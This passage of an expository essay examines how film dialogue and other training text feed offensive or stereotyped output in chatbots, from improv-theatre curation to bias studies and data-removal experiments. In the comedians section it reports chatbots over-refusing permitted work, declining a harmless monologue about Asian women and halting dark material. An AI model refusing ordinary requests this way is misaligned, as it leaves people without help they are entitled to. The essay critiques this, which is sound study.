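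The performers soon gave people more control over the chatbot. In one game, A.L.Ex. displayed several possible replies on a screen, and an audience volunteer chose one to read aloud. Mathewson and Mirowski found that these scenes lacked energy because the volunteer had to watch both the screen and the actor. The volunteer also had to read any offensive reply before rejecting it. *Improvised Comedy as a Turing Test* (Mathewson and Mirowski, 2017) reports that a human operator could also take over from the chatbot remotely. By then A.L.Ex. had given 30 performances to almost 3,000 people.

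### Improbotics

In the show Improbotics, actors called "Cyborgs" delivered the chatbot's lines (Mathewson and Mirowski, *Improbotics*, 2018). Another actor, the "Puppet", received lines typed by a person, and the rest of the cast made up their own. At the end, the audience guessed who had played each role.

To get a line for the Cyborg, an operator typed a description of what was happening in the scene. A.L.Ex. wrote ten candidate replies and showed the operator the four it rated most probable. The operator could choose one or more, or reject all four and type a new description. A computer voice read each chosen line into the Cyborg's headphones. The Cyborg could skip a line that was irrelevant or out of date, so two people had a chance to stop each reply.

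Having four candidates makes it easier for the operator to avoid an offensive one. Suppose each candidate independently has a 5% chance of being offensive. The operator would then see at least one offensive line on about 18.5% of screens (1 − 0.95^4), but all four would be offensive on only about one screen in 160,000 (0.05^4). In practice, the candidates all respond to the same description, so a hostile scene could produce four offensive replies much more often than that.

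The operator also had to work quickly, because stopping to think about an ambiguous line would have lengthened an already long silence. The system's median response time was more than two seconds, and some responses took up to four, whereas people in conversation often leave gaps of only a fifth of a second. The actors filled the silence with gestures and movement.

Mathewson and Mirowski warned that many of the films were more than half a century old, which strongly biased the training text towards offensive or outdated references. They concluded that a person had to select the lines to keep the system from being "immediately offensive". Their warning applies more to stereotypes and dated references than to swearing, and most of the training text was probably newer than they implied.

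They had practical reasons for using subtitles anyway. Unlike theatre and film scripts, subtitles were publicly available, and they contained informal, realistic language. Improvisers also often borrow from films and television series. A large collection of improvised scenes might have been better, but none existed. These reasons are convincing for a comedy show with an operator, but they wouldn't justify letting the same model answer hotel guests unsupervised.

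Mathewson and Mirowski suggested adding automatic detection of offensive language but had not done so. They cited the classifier, trained on tweets, that Peter Henderson and colleagues had used on the Cornell corpus. Such classifiers often flag harmless film lines by mistake. In Improbotics, these mistakes would have mattered less than in an ordinary chatbot, because the operator would nearly always have had a candidate left to choose. If a classifier wrongly blocked half of all harmless candidates at random, it would block all ten only about 0.1% of the time.

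Nobody measured how well human selection kept out offensive lines. The researchers surveyed performers and audience members about control, realism, skill, the equipment and concentration, but not about offence. They also compared 2,248 lines from the chatbot with lines from actors and plays on sentence length, difficult words, sentiment and errors. They could have measured the effect of selection by counting the chatbot's offensive lines and recording which ones the operators rejected. At the rate the classifier reported for the Cornell corpus, about 51 of the 2,248 lines would have been offensive.

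### From film chatbots to large language models

Later versions of the show used large language models trained on far more than films. *Designing and Evaluating Dialogue LLMs for Co-Creative Improvised Theatre* (Branch, Mirowski and colleagues, 2024) describes 26 performances at the 2023 Edinburgh Festival Fringe, attended by more than 1,750 people. Speech recognition transcribed the scene for GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, which continuously generated possible lines. One person typed in extra context, and another, the curator, chose lines on a tablet without knowing which model had generated them.

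The new models made more sense than A.L.Ex., but they tended to answer like helpful assistants, and some of the company worried that they were less funny. The performers therefore added buttons for requesting "more snarky" or "more punny" replies, and asked for "irreverent wit" in their instructions for one game. The crew now had to push polite models towards conflict, whereas A.L.Ex.'s operator had been there partly to hold back what the model had learned from films.

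Branch and colleagues found that the curators did not consistently choose the most appropriate lines. A curator had to listen to the scene while reading a constant stream of candidate lines, which appeared after a delay. One performer complained that there were too many lines and that the curator needed to select them carefully. Another, while curating, pressed the button too soon and made the robot talk over an actor. The study did not count offensive lines, and these mistakes don't prove that any got through, because noticing a slur is easier than finding the best line. But a tired or distracted curator could easily miss a stereotype in a polite joke.

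*The Theater Stage as Laboratory* (Mirowski, Branch and Mathewson, 2025), a review of live comedy systems, compares the curator and actor to a writers' room because both interpret the model's text before the audience hears it. For the 2024 Fringe, augmented-reality glasses that displayed lines in the actor's view replaced the earpiece. There was no longer a separate curator, so the actor had to choose the lines while performing and trying to keep eye contact with a scene partner.

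The actors who delivered the models' lines thought audiences preferred a prompt reply to a better one that came late, which gives whoever selects the lines a reason to hurry. Mirowski and colleagues argue that researchers should test comedy systems before live audiences, and list surveys and measurements of laughter among the available methods. However, laughter is a poor test for offence, since an audience may laugh at a slur from shock, or because most of them don't belong to the group it insults.

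### What comedians said about moderation

In *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, Mirowski, Love, Mathewson and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) reported how 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work felt about the limits on newer chatbots. Ten took part at the Edinburgh Fringe in August 2023 and ten online. In a three-hour workshop, each spent about 45 minutes writing comedy with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, completed questionnaires and joined an hour-long group discussion.

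The comedians rated the chatbots 54.6 out of 100 on average as creative tools, where 50 is mediocre and 90 is excellent. Many found the jokes bland. One compared them to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". Evidently, moderation had removed some open prejudice but left the material dated and unfunny.

Several participants said that moderation shut out minority perspectives. One asked for a comic monologue about Asian women and instead got a statement about a respectful and inclusive environment. Another said the chatbot had written a monologue from the perspective of a white man. A third had to find other ways to say "white supremacy" and "terrorist", and argued that people of colour would run into this more often because they have more reason to discuss such subjects. A comedian whose show is about who decides what is politically correct complained that the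 model removed gay language to make the material more acceptable.

They also thought moderation interfered with satire. Comedians distinguish "punching up", or mocking people with power, from "punching down" at people without it. A satirist may need to put a bigoted remark in a character's mouth to ridicule it, just as a screenwriter gives Crane his line so that the hotel's owner can dismiss him. Members of a group may also use a slur for that group among themselves. Mirowski and colleagues argue that a chatbot can't make these distinctions without knowing who is speaking, who is listening and why. Some participants wanted to set the filters themselves, since writers already decide what to cut before a performance.

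These complaints show how moderation can fail, but not how often it does. The researchers expected to hear about bias, censorship, missing context and sameness, and their questions covered all four. They did not repeat the same requests with different groups, even though chatbots can answer the same request differently each time. If a chatbot refused 20% of such monologues at random, there would be a 16% chance (0.2 × 0.8) that it would refuse the one about Asian women and write the one about a white man. A fair test would send each request many times for each group and compare the refusal rates.

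The researchers recommended letting communities of artists help decide how a model should handle offensive language, and giving the model more information about the performance. They acknowledged that handing this responsibility to a smaller community has its own risks.

### The case for moderation

Models that write jokes can produce stereotypes without being asked to. In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) gave six open language models the openings of 10,000 Reddit jokes and had each model write five endings for each opening. The openings contained no stereotypes, although the original punchlines did. A language model judged about 58% of the completed jokes to be stereotypical. The share would presumably be lower with ordinary openings.

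Dogra and colleagues then used a program to pick the funniest of the five endings. Among the endings it picked, jokes with stereotypes scored up to 7% higher for humour on average than jokes without them. The program was trained on Reddit users' votes, so it may reflect what those users like. But a human curator who chooses lines for laughs could also favour stereotypes.

The evidence from human judges is weaker. Judging from the reported percentages, in a separate set of satirical headlines written by three models, 25 of the 117 headlines people found funny were stereotypical (21%), compared with 21 of the 158 they didn't find funny (13%). Chance could explain this difference. The program that labelled the headlines also called more than 80% of the original, serious ones toxic, so we can't learn much from its toxicity figures for satire.

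One comedian suggested that writers could moderate the model's output themselves through their instructions to it. Dogra and colleagues tested a simple version of this by telling two models to complete the jokes without being offensive.

| Model | Stereotypical, ordinary request | Stereotypical, told not to offend | Toxic, ordinary request | Toxic, told not to offend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 60.9% | 51.6% | 48.2% | 46.3% |
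| Mistral 8B | 60.9% | 43.9% | 27.1% | 26.1% |

The instruction noticeably reduced stereotypes but hardly changed toxicity. A professional comedian can discard the bad jokes, but someone who asks a chatbot for a joke to send to a colleague may not recognise the stereotype, and the colleague never agreed to hear edgy comedy.

Mirowski and colleagues themselves present accountability as another argument for moderation. A comedian who uses a reclaimed slur can claim to belong to the group and has to face the audience afterwards. A chatbot can't do either, so members of the group may object to its using the word even if it interprets the context correctly. A public chatbot also can't reliably tell whether its user is a comedian. One participant complained that a chatbot had stopped helping with dark material, apparently because it treated the writer as suicidal. This response was a nuisance for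 the comedian but could protect a user who really was in danger.

Cultural differences complicate both positions. *HumorRank* (2026), which ranks models by how funny they are, warns in its ethics statement that the line between humour and offence depends heavily on audience and setting. It makes people who adapt the system for other uses responsible for moderation. It also warns that models trained mainly on Western text may undervalue other communities' humour, which supports the comedians' complaint that moderation imposes one culture's standards.

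There is a strong case for moderating a chatbot that anyone can use, but it doesn't justify refusing a monologue merely because it is about Asian women. The request contains no insult, and a check on the finished monologue could still stop a demeaning joke. Satire that depends on bigoted language is harder to moderate. A separate setting for writers would help comedians, but people who want hateful material could choose it too.

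### Selecting replies outside a theatre

Human selection is unusually easy in theatre because the crew follows one conversation at a time and everyone in the room can hear it. The audience has come to see a chatbot make mistakes, and an actor can answer an offensive line in character or turn the joke against it. A guest who gets Crane's reply from a hotel's chatbot has no crew or actor to step in.

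Reading every reply would be a lot of work for a popular service. At four seconds each, a million replies would take about 1,100 hours, or 139 eight-hour shifts. Users would also have to wait for an answer and accept that strangers were reading their conversations.

A service could instead have a person review only the replies that a classifier flags. If the classifier flagged 0.3% of a million replies, the reviewer could read those 3,000 in a little over three hours. The reviewer could approve harmless lines, such as the one about a gay brother's wedding, but would never see the offensive replies that the classifier missed.

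*Nothing, Forever*, an AI-generated parody of the sitcom *Seinfeld*, shows the risk of relying on automatic moderation. It streamed around the clock on the video site Twitch in 2023. When its usual OpenAI model failed, the makers switched to an older one. In a statement quoted by Kotaku, they said that OpenAI's moderation tools had worked with the usual model but not with the replacement. 404 Media's *'This…Is Horrible'* says the backup system had no content moderation at all. The main character told a transphobic joke, and Twitch banned the show for at least 14 days, according to The Guardian's *AI-generated Seinfeld parody banned on Twitch over transphobic standup bit* (2023). An alert curator would probably have stopped the joke, but a continuous stream needs curators day and night.

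Even when a person reads every reply, some offensive ones will get through:

share of replies that offend = share that would offend without a check × share of those that the person misses

If 5% of replies are offensive and the person misses one in ten of them, 0.5% of replies still reach users as offensive content, and the chance of seeing at least one grows over a long conversation. People may miss more when offensive replies are rare, because they stop expecting them.

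Human selection is more practical when somebody would be writing the message anyway. For example, a hotel chatbot could suggest four replies to a guest's message, and the clerk could choose one or write another. This would save the clerk some typing and leave a named person responsible for the answer. But it would depend on the clerk's judgement, and a clerk like Crane might choose "Not for your kind".

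## How much of this content still comes through in today's models?

Several companies have trained large language models on film subtitles, and models from 2025 and 2026 still produce stereotypes that are common in films. Nobody has measured how much of this stereotyping comes from film. The closest experiment, from 2023, suggests that books and web pages contributed more to a model's toxic output than subtitles did.

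### Subtitles among other text

A chatbot of the 2010s might learn to converse from film dialogue alone, but film dialogue is a small part of the text used to train a large language model. The Pile, a collection that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020 for training such models, contains 886 gigabytes of text from 22 sources. Film and television subtitles from OpenSubtitles make up 13.9 gigabytes, or 1.6%. Three collections of books make up 14%, and the largest collection of web pages makes up 28%.

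Reisner's 2024 Atlantic article, *There's No Longer Any Doubt That Hollywood Writing Is Powering AI*, reported that companies had trained AI models on OpenSubtitles dialogue from more than 53,000 films and 85,000 television episodes. Nieman Lab names Apple, Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce, Bloomberg and Anthropic, and says they did this without permission or payment. According to The A.V. Club's *AI is training itself on Hollywood's subtitles more than its scripts*, the titles include every film nominated for the Best Picture Oscar from 1950 to 2016. Some of these films date from the Production Code era. The investigation appeared in 2024, so it doesn't show whether the companies also trained their current models on subtitles.

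Large models can process more of a scene at once than chatbots trained on pairs of lines, but early ones still covered little of the story. The models that Longpre and colleagues trained in 2023 processed 512 tokens at a time. The subtitles used for A.L.Ex. averaged about 8,500 words and punctuation marks per film, so 512 tokens cover roughly 6% of a film's dialogue. Crane's insult and his dismissal two scenes later would usually fall in separate passages. A model trained on whole films at once has a better chance of learning that he is punished.

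### Film lines with an assistant's label

Developers also turn scripts into role-play data, which teaches a model to speak as a particular character. One public dataset has about 13,000 short conversations, many of them from the Cornell Movie-Dialogs Corpus. Each entry gives two characters' names, an invented description of each, a sentence or two about the scene, and the film lines. The first speaker's line is labeled "user" and the reply is labeled "assistant".

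The labels assign the assistant's role to some odd characters. In an entry from *Air Force One*, an official says that the administration does not negotiate with terrorists, and the assistant's reply, "Pity", is the terrorist leader's line. In another entry, someone asks a group of friends what they are up to, and the assistant answers with a mild vulgarity.

Developers usually train a model only on the assistant's turns, so it learns:

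P(assistant's reply | descriptions, scene, user's turn)

Character descriptions could solve a problem with plain subtitle pairs, which don't identify the speaker. If the description says that Crane despises immigrants, the model can learn "Not for your kind" as something a bigot would say. But the descriptions in this dataset are formulaic and sometimes wrong. Many give the character a troubled past and a deep need to prove themselves, and one describes Marshall, the president in *Air Force One*, as a Secret Service agent. A similar description might present Crane as a loyal clerk with high standards, and the model would then learn that loyal clerks turn immigrants away. If a developer removed the descriptions to save space, Crane's line would become the assistant's answer to a question about a room.

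*When Harry Meets Superman* (2025), a study of role-playing models, uses a film dialogue dataset called PRODIGy and acknowledges that the dataset's fictional characters may introduce stereotyped roles.

### A survey of film characters

Chi, Jamalova and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Sharpens Gender Gaps*, used a language model to estimate what film characters believe about men and women. They built a simulated version, or agent, of each of 734 lead characters (484 men and 250 women) in 160 American films released between 1990 and 2019. Characters averaged 180 lines of dialogue and 133 descriptions of actions.

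Chi and colleagues had a language model analyze each character's material three times, once each as a psychologist, a linguist and a sociologist, and write five observations each time. They then gave GPT-5-mini the 15 observations, along with the character's name, age and period, and had it predict how the character would answer three questions from the World Values Survey. They compared these predictions with the answers of real Americans in the same decades.

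Female characters rejected all three statements more strongly than male characters did. The researchers report *t* values, which divide the gap between two averages by its margin of uncertainty. These grow with the number of characters, so they don't directly show how large a gap is. If men's and women's answers were about equally spread out, the gap in standard deviations is:

gap = t × √(1/250 + 1/484)

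| Statement | t | Gap between male and female characters | Characters' average minus real average, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men should have more right to scarce jobs | 11.17 | 0.87 standard deviations | +1.57 |
| Men make better political leaders | 15.64 | 1.22 standard deviations | −0.77 |
| University matters more for a boy | 14.81 | 1.15 standard deviations | −1.21 |

By the usual rule of thumb, a gap above 0.8 is large. The gaps among real Americans were modest and changed little over time. Those among characters were wider and jumped from decade to decade without a clear trend. Chi and colleagues suggest that stories exaggerate differences because they set admirable characters against ones whose views the audience is meant to reject.

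The last column of the table complicates this account. On a five-point scale, the characters were more egalitarian than real people about leaders and university but far less egalitarian about jobs, and it is hard to see why films would push attitudes in opposite directions on such similar questions.

Part of the gender gap may also have come from GPT-5-mini rather than the scripts. Chi and colleagues did not tell the model to answer as a man or a woman, but the prompt included names, and a model can usually infer gender from a name like Kate or Frank. They conclude that the differences emerged from the characters' behaviour, though they acknowledge that the answers mix the script with the model's existing assumptions. To help separate the two, they suggest having the model answer from the name, age and period alone. If the gap stayed the same, the scripts would have added little to it.

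The analysis also treats all 734 characters as independent, although several come from each film, so the results are less certain than the *t* values suggest. The study covers only films from 1990 onward, so it provides no evidence about older ones.

### Stereotypes behind acceptable answers

Safety training has made openly prejudiced replies much rarer, but a model can still associate men with careers and women with families. Lee and Lai looked for such associations in five models that reason in writing before they answer (*Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, 2025, preprint of a paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*). They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words as fast as they can and usually take longer when the sorting rule contradicts a common association.

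Lee and Lai counted the tokens in a model's reasoning instead of measuring its speed. In one condition, they told the model to sort men's names under "career" and women's under "family". In the other, they reversed the rule. In their illustration, a model uses 64 tokens to sort "Steve" under "career" and 192 to sort the same name under "family". For each test, they calculated:

d = (average tokens against the association − average tokens with it) / standard deviation of the token counts

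Three of the ten tests were on race, three on gender and four on other subjects, including one on flowers and insects. Each of the three commercial models answered 12,920 prompts. The table shows results from the six tests on race and gender, but its refusal figures come from all ten.

| Model | Tests with more reasoning against the stereotype | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 6 of 6 | 5.9% |
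| Qwen3 8B | 6 of 6 | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5 of 6 | One |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 6 | 18.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None (less reasoning in all 6) | 21.3% |

In o3-mini, the effect size *d* was moderate to large in nine of the ten tests, ranging from 0.53 to 1.26. The model used an average of 53% more reasoning tokens when the rule went against the association. In DeepSeek-R1, *d* ranged from 0.12 to 0.72 in eight tests.

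Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes recognised the Implicit Association Test, naming it in about 16% of its reasoning. Lee and Lai attribute the model's reversed results to safety training, but they also found that recognising the test didn't explain the token counts, so the cause remains unclear.

Nearly all the refusals came in the race tests, where one rule insults Black people by pairing their names with unpleasant words and the other does the same to white people. The rule insulting Black people accounted for 84% of Claude's refusals, whereas the rule insulting white people accounted for 85% of o3-mini's. Lee and Lai worry that o3-mini's refusals reinforce stereotypes by suppressing examples that contradict them.

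The test shows that a model has learned an association, but not whether the association affects its decisions, which is the practical concern. Extra reasoning is not itself a prejudiced answer. All five models also used more tokens when they had to pair insects with pleasant words, which is harmless.

In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models and found hidden bias in every category. Average scores were highest for race (0.61) and socioeconomic status (0.56), where zero means no bias. Models with stronger hidden associations were more likely to make discriminatory choices in medical scenarios. Reasoning step by step did not significantly reduce the bias.

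*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) is slightly more encouraging, since it found that reasoning reduced some biases. The study used a word association test in which a model assigns each word on a list to one of two groups. For gender and careers, the score is:

score = share of career words given to the man + share of family words given to the woman − 1

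A model that gives Ben seven of eight career words and Julia six of eight family words scores 0.875 + 0.75 − 1, or about 0.63. A model that assigns words at random would score about zero.

### Playing a villain

Someone who asks a model to play a bigot wants offensive lines, at least within the story. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models play characters from four moral groups, ranging from paragons such as Jean Valjean to villains. They used 800 characters from 325 scenes, with 200 in each group. Most of the works they name are novels, so the results concern fiction in general more than film.

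A language model judged each performance, deducting one to five points for every action or remark that was out of character:

score = 5 − 0.5 × total deductions − 0.1 × largest deduction + 0.15 × number of turns

In one scene, two scheming fantasy rulers, Maeve and Erawan, try to outwit each other. The judge deducted four points from GLM-4.6's Maeve for one reckless provocation, and it deducted five points from Claude Opus 4.1's Maeve for giving away vital information and three for snarling with rage. If each version had spoken six times, GLM-4.6's Maeve would score 3.5 and Claude's 1.4.

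| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragon | 3.21 |
| Good but flawed | 3.14 |
| Selfish | 2.71 |
| Villain | 2.62 |

Scores drop most between flawed heroes and selfish characters, rather than between selfish characters and outright villains. GLM-4.6 played villains best, scoring 2.96, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 2.48 and Qwen3-Max came last with 2.33. Letting models reason first did not help.

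Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which discourages lying and manipulation. This is plausible but unproven, because they did not compare the same model before and after safety training. Their figures for individual traits only partly fit the explanation. Among villains, models lost more points for characters described as loyal (3.74 on average) than for cruel ones (3.33). Villains may simply be harder to write, or rarer in the training text. They made up only 2.6% of characters in the full dataset from which the researchers drew their test.

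Models that play villains poorly don't necessarily make them polite. They often replaced scheming with insults and threats, and Claude Opus 4.1 turned Maeve and Erawan's battle of wits into a shouting match. If the same thing happened with Crane, he would yell at the couple instead of saying coldly, "Not for your kind," and safety training would have made the scene ruder but no less prejudiced.

Models can also adopt a character's values when asked. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 consistently gave low scores to caring for others and to fairness when they completed a questionnaire about moral values while playing eight toxic characters. Neither study counted racist or sexist lines, so we don't know how often a model asked to play a villain adds prejudice that the user did not request.

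### Film, web, book or prompt?

In *He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen*, an opinion article, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) describe the stories that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot wrote in response to 112 prompts. The men in these stories had plans and ambitions, while the women had emotions, relationships and people to care for. Film stories follow a similar pattern, but so do many novels. McKenna and Tshuma attribute the pattern in the chatbots' stories to the vast body of text the models were trained on, without singling out a source.

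Even a famous film is hard to identify as the source of a model's output. A screenwriter told Reisner that AI had produced close imitations of *The Godfather*, but could not prove where they came from. Fans quote the film across the web, so a model could learn its lines without training on its subtitles. Stereotypes are even harder to trace because they have no fixed wording. A model could have learned the idea that women can't read maps from a film, a joke book or a driving forum.

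The size of each source gives a rough idea of what to expect. Suppose that subtitles make up 1.6% of the training text, as in the Pile, and contain stereotypes three times as often as the rest. Their share of all the stereotypes would be:

(1.6 × 3) / (1.6 × 3 + 98.4) = 4.7%

By this estimate, more than 95% of the stereotypes would come from elsewhere. But the calculation assumes that every example has the same influence. Film dialogue might influence a chatbot more than the same amount of encyclopedia text, because it is more like conversation.

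*Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026), a study of role-playing models, warns that biases can come from users' instructions as well as the training data. A developer can measure the prompt's effect by giving the same model two versions of a request, such as "Write a scene in a hotel" and "Write a scene in a hotel in 1935 with a snobbish clerk". If prejudice appears only in the second scene, the prompt triggered it, although the model must still have learned from its training text how such a clerk would talk.

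### Training with and without film

To separate the effect of film text from that of other sources, researchers would have to train models that differ only in that text. At least four versions would be useful.

| Version | Film text | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| A | Films from all periods | Compared with B, the effect of film |
| B | None, with the same amount of ordinary conversation instead | Compared with A, the effect of film |
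| C | Only films from 1935–59 | Compared with D, the effect of a film's age |
| D | Only films from 1990–2014, with the same number of words as C | Compared with C, the effect of a film's age |

Version B needs replacement text because training on less dialogue might itself change the model. Versions C and D should have the same mix of genres, since genre affected job stereotypes in Hollywood films far more than the films' age did. The researchers would then give every model the same prompts, before and after the same safety training, and have people label the replies.

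Researchers would also need several models of each version, because random choices in training can shift the results. If film dialogue raises a bias score by 1.5 points and otherwise identical models typically differ by about one point, researchers would need about eight models of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

Longpre and colleagues trained models on the Pile with one group of sources removed at a time, which comes close to comparing models trained with and without film subtitles. They divided the Pile's 22 sources into nine groups. By elimination, the film subtitles must be in the group they call "social", along with YouTube captions, chat logs, emails and similar text. Film subtitles make up about two fifths of that group in the original Pile.

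They then had each model continue three kinds of prompt and used the Perspective classifier to find toxic continuations. For ordinary prompts, the table gives the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. For prompts about gender, race and religion, it gives the average share of toxic continuations.

| Text removed | Share of the Pile removed | After harmless prompts | After toxic prompts | After prompts about gender, race and religion |
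|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 45.4% | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Social, including film subtitles | 1.2% | 47.2% | 85.4% | 4.7% |
| Books | 6.9% | 43.5% | 87.4% | 4.0% |
| Web pages linked from Reddit | 6.9% | 42.1% | 88.0% | 4.3% |
| General web pages | 26.9% | 46.2% | 87.8% | 4.3% |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | 49.4% | 89.0% | 4.8% |

Removing the group of training data that includes the subtitles hardly changed how the model continued prompts about gender, race and religion. Removing books or web pages slightly reduced toxic continuations, but the margins of error are about 0.6 to 0.8 points, so even these differences may be due to chance.

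For toxic prompts, removing the social group lowered the figure by 3.5 points, more than removing any other group did. Perhaps a model learns from conversations to answer hostility with hostility, as characters do in a film quarrel. But the figure for harmless prompts rose by 1.8 points, and the researchers trained only one model for each row, so this may be chance too. Their toxicity measure would also miss a politely worded stereotype.

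Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, measured stereotypes directly in small fill-in-the-blank models that they trained on 100 million words of text, including subtitles, books, Wikipedia and speech to children. Classifiers marked 3.1% of the sentences in this collection as toxic, compared with 0.95% in their reconstruction of BERT's training text.

When the researchers removed every toxic or hateful sentence, the model's preference for stereotypes fell substantially. Removing the same number of harmless sentences had a smaller effect, so the improvement did not come only from having less text. Bias fell surprisingly little when a language model instead rewrote the toxic sentences in polite language. The researchers suggest that the language model may have introduced its own biases. It was also told to keep the meaning of each sentence, so a prejudiced remark could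 remain prejudiced after the rewrite.

This is good evidence that training on offensive text makes a model, at least a small one, more prone to stereotypes. It doesn't show how much of the effect came from film, because Trhlik and colleagues removed toxic sentences from all the sources together.

Researchers could use the same method to answer that question without much computing time. Each small model took about 30 hours to train on one graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for a standard BERT. Training sixteen models, eight with film text and eight without, would therefore take about 480 hours. Small models are a reasonable guide to larger ones of the same kind, since methods for reducing bias affected them and BERT in very similar ways. But the small models can't hold a conversation, so researchers would have to repeat any promising result with a chatbot.

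Comparing decades would be harder because OpenSubtitles has fewer than 100 titles for each year before 1950. A thousand films from 1935–59 would provide about 8.5 million words. That is enough to replace a twelfth of the small models' training text, but very little for a large model. Researchers would also need to check the rest of the training text for film quotations, because a model that had never trained on the subtitles of *Gone with the Wind* could still learn its dialogue from fans' web pages.
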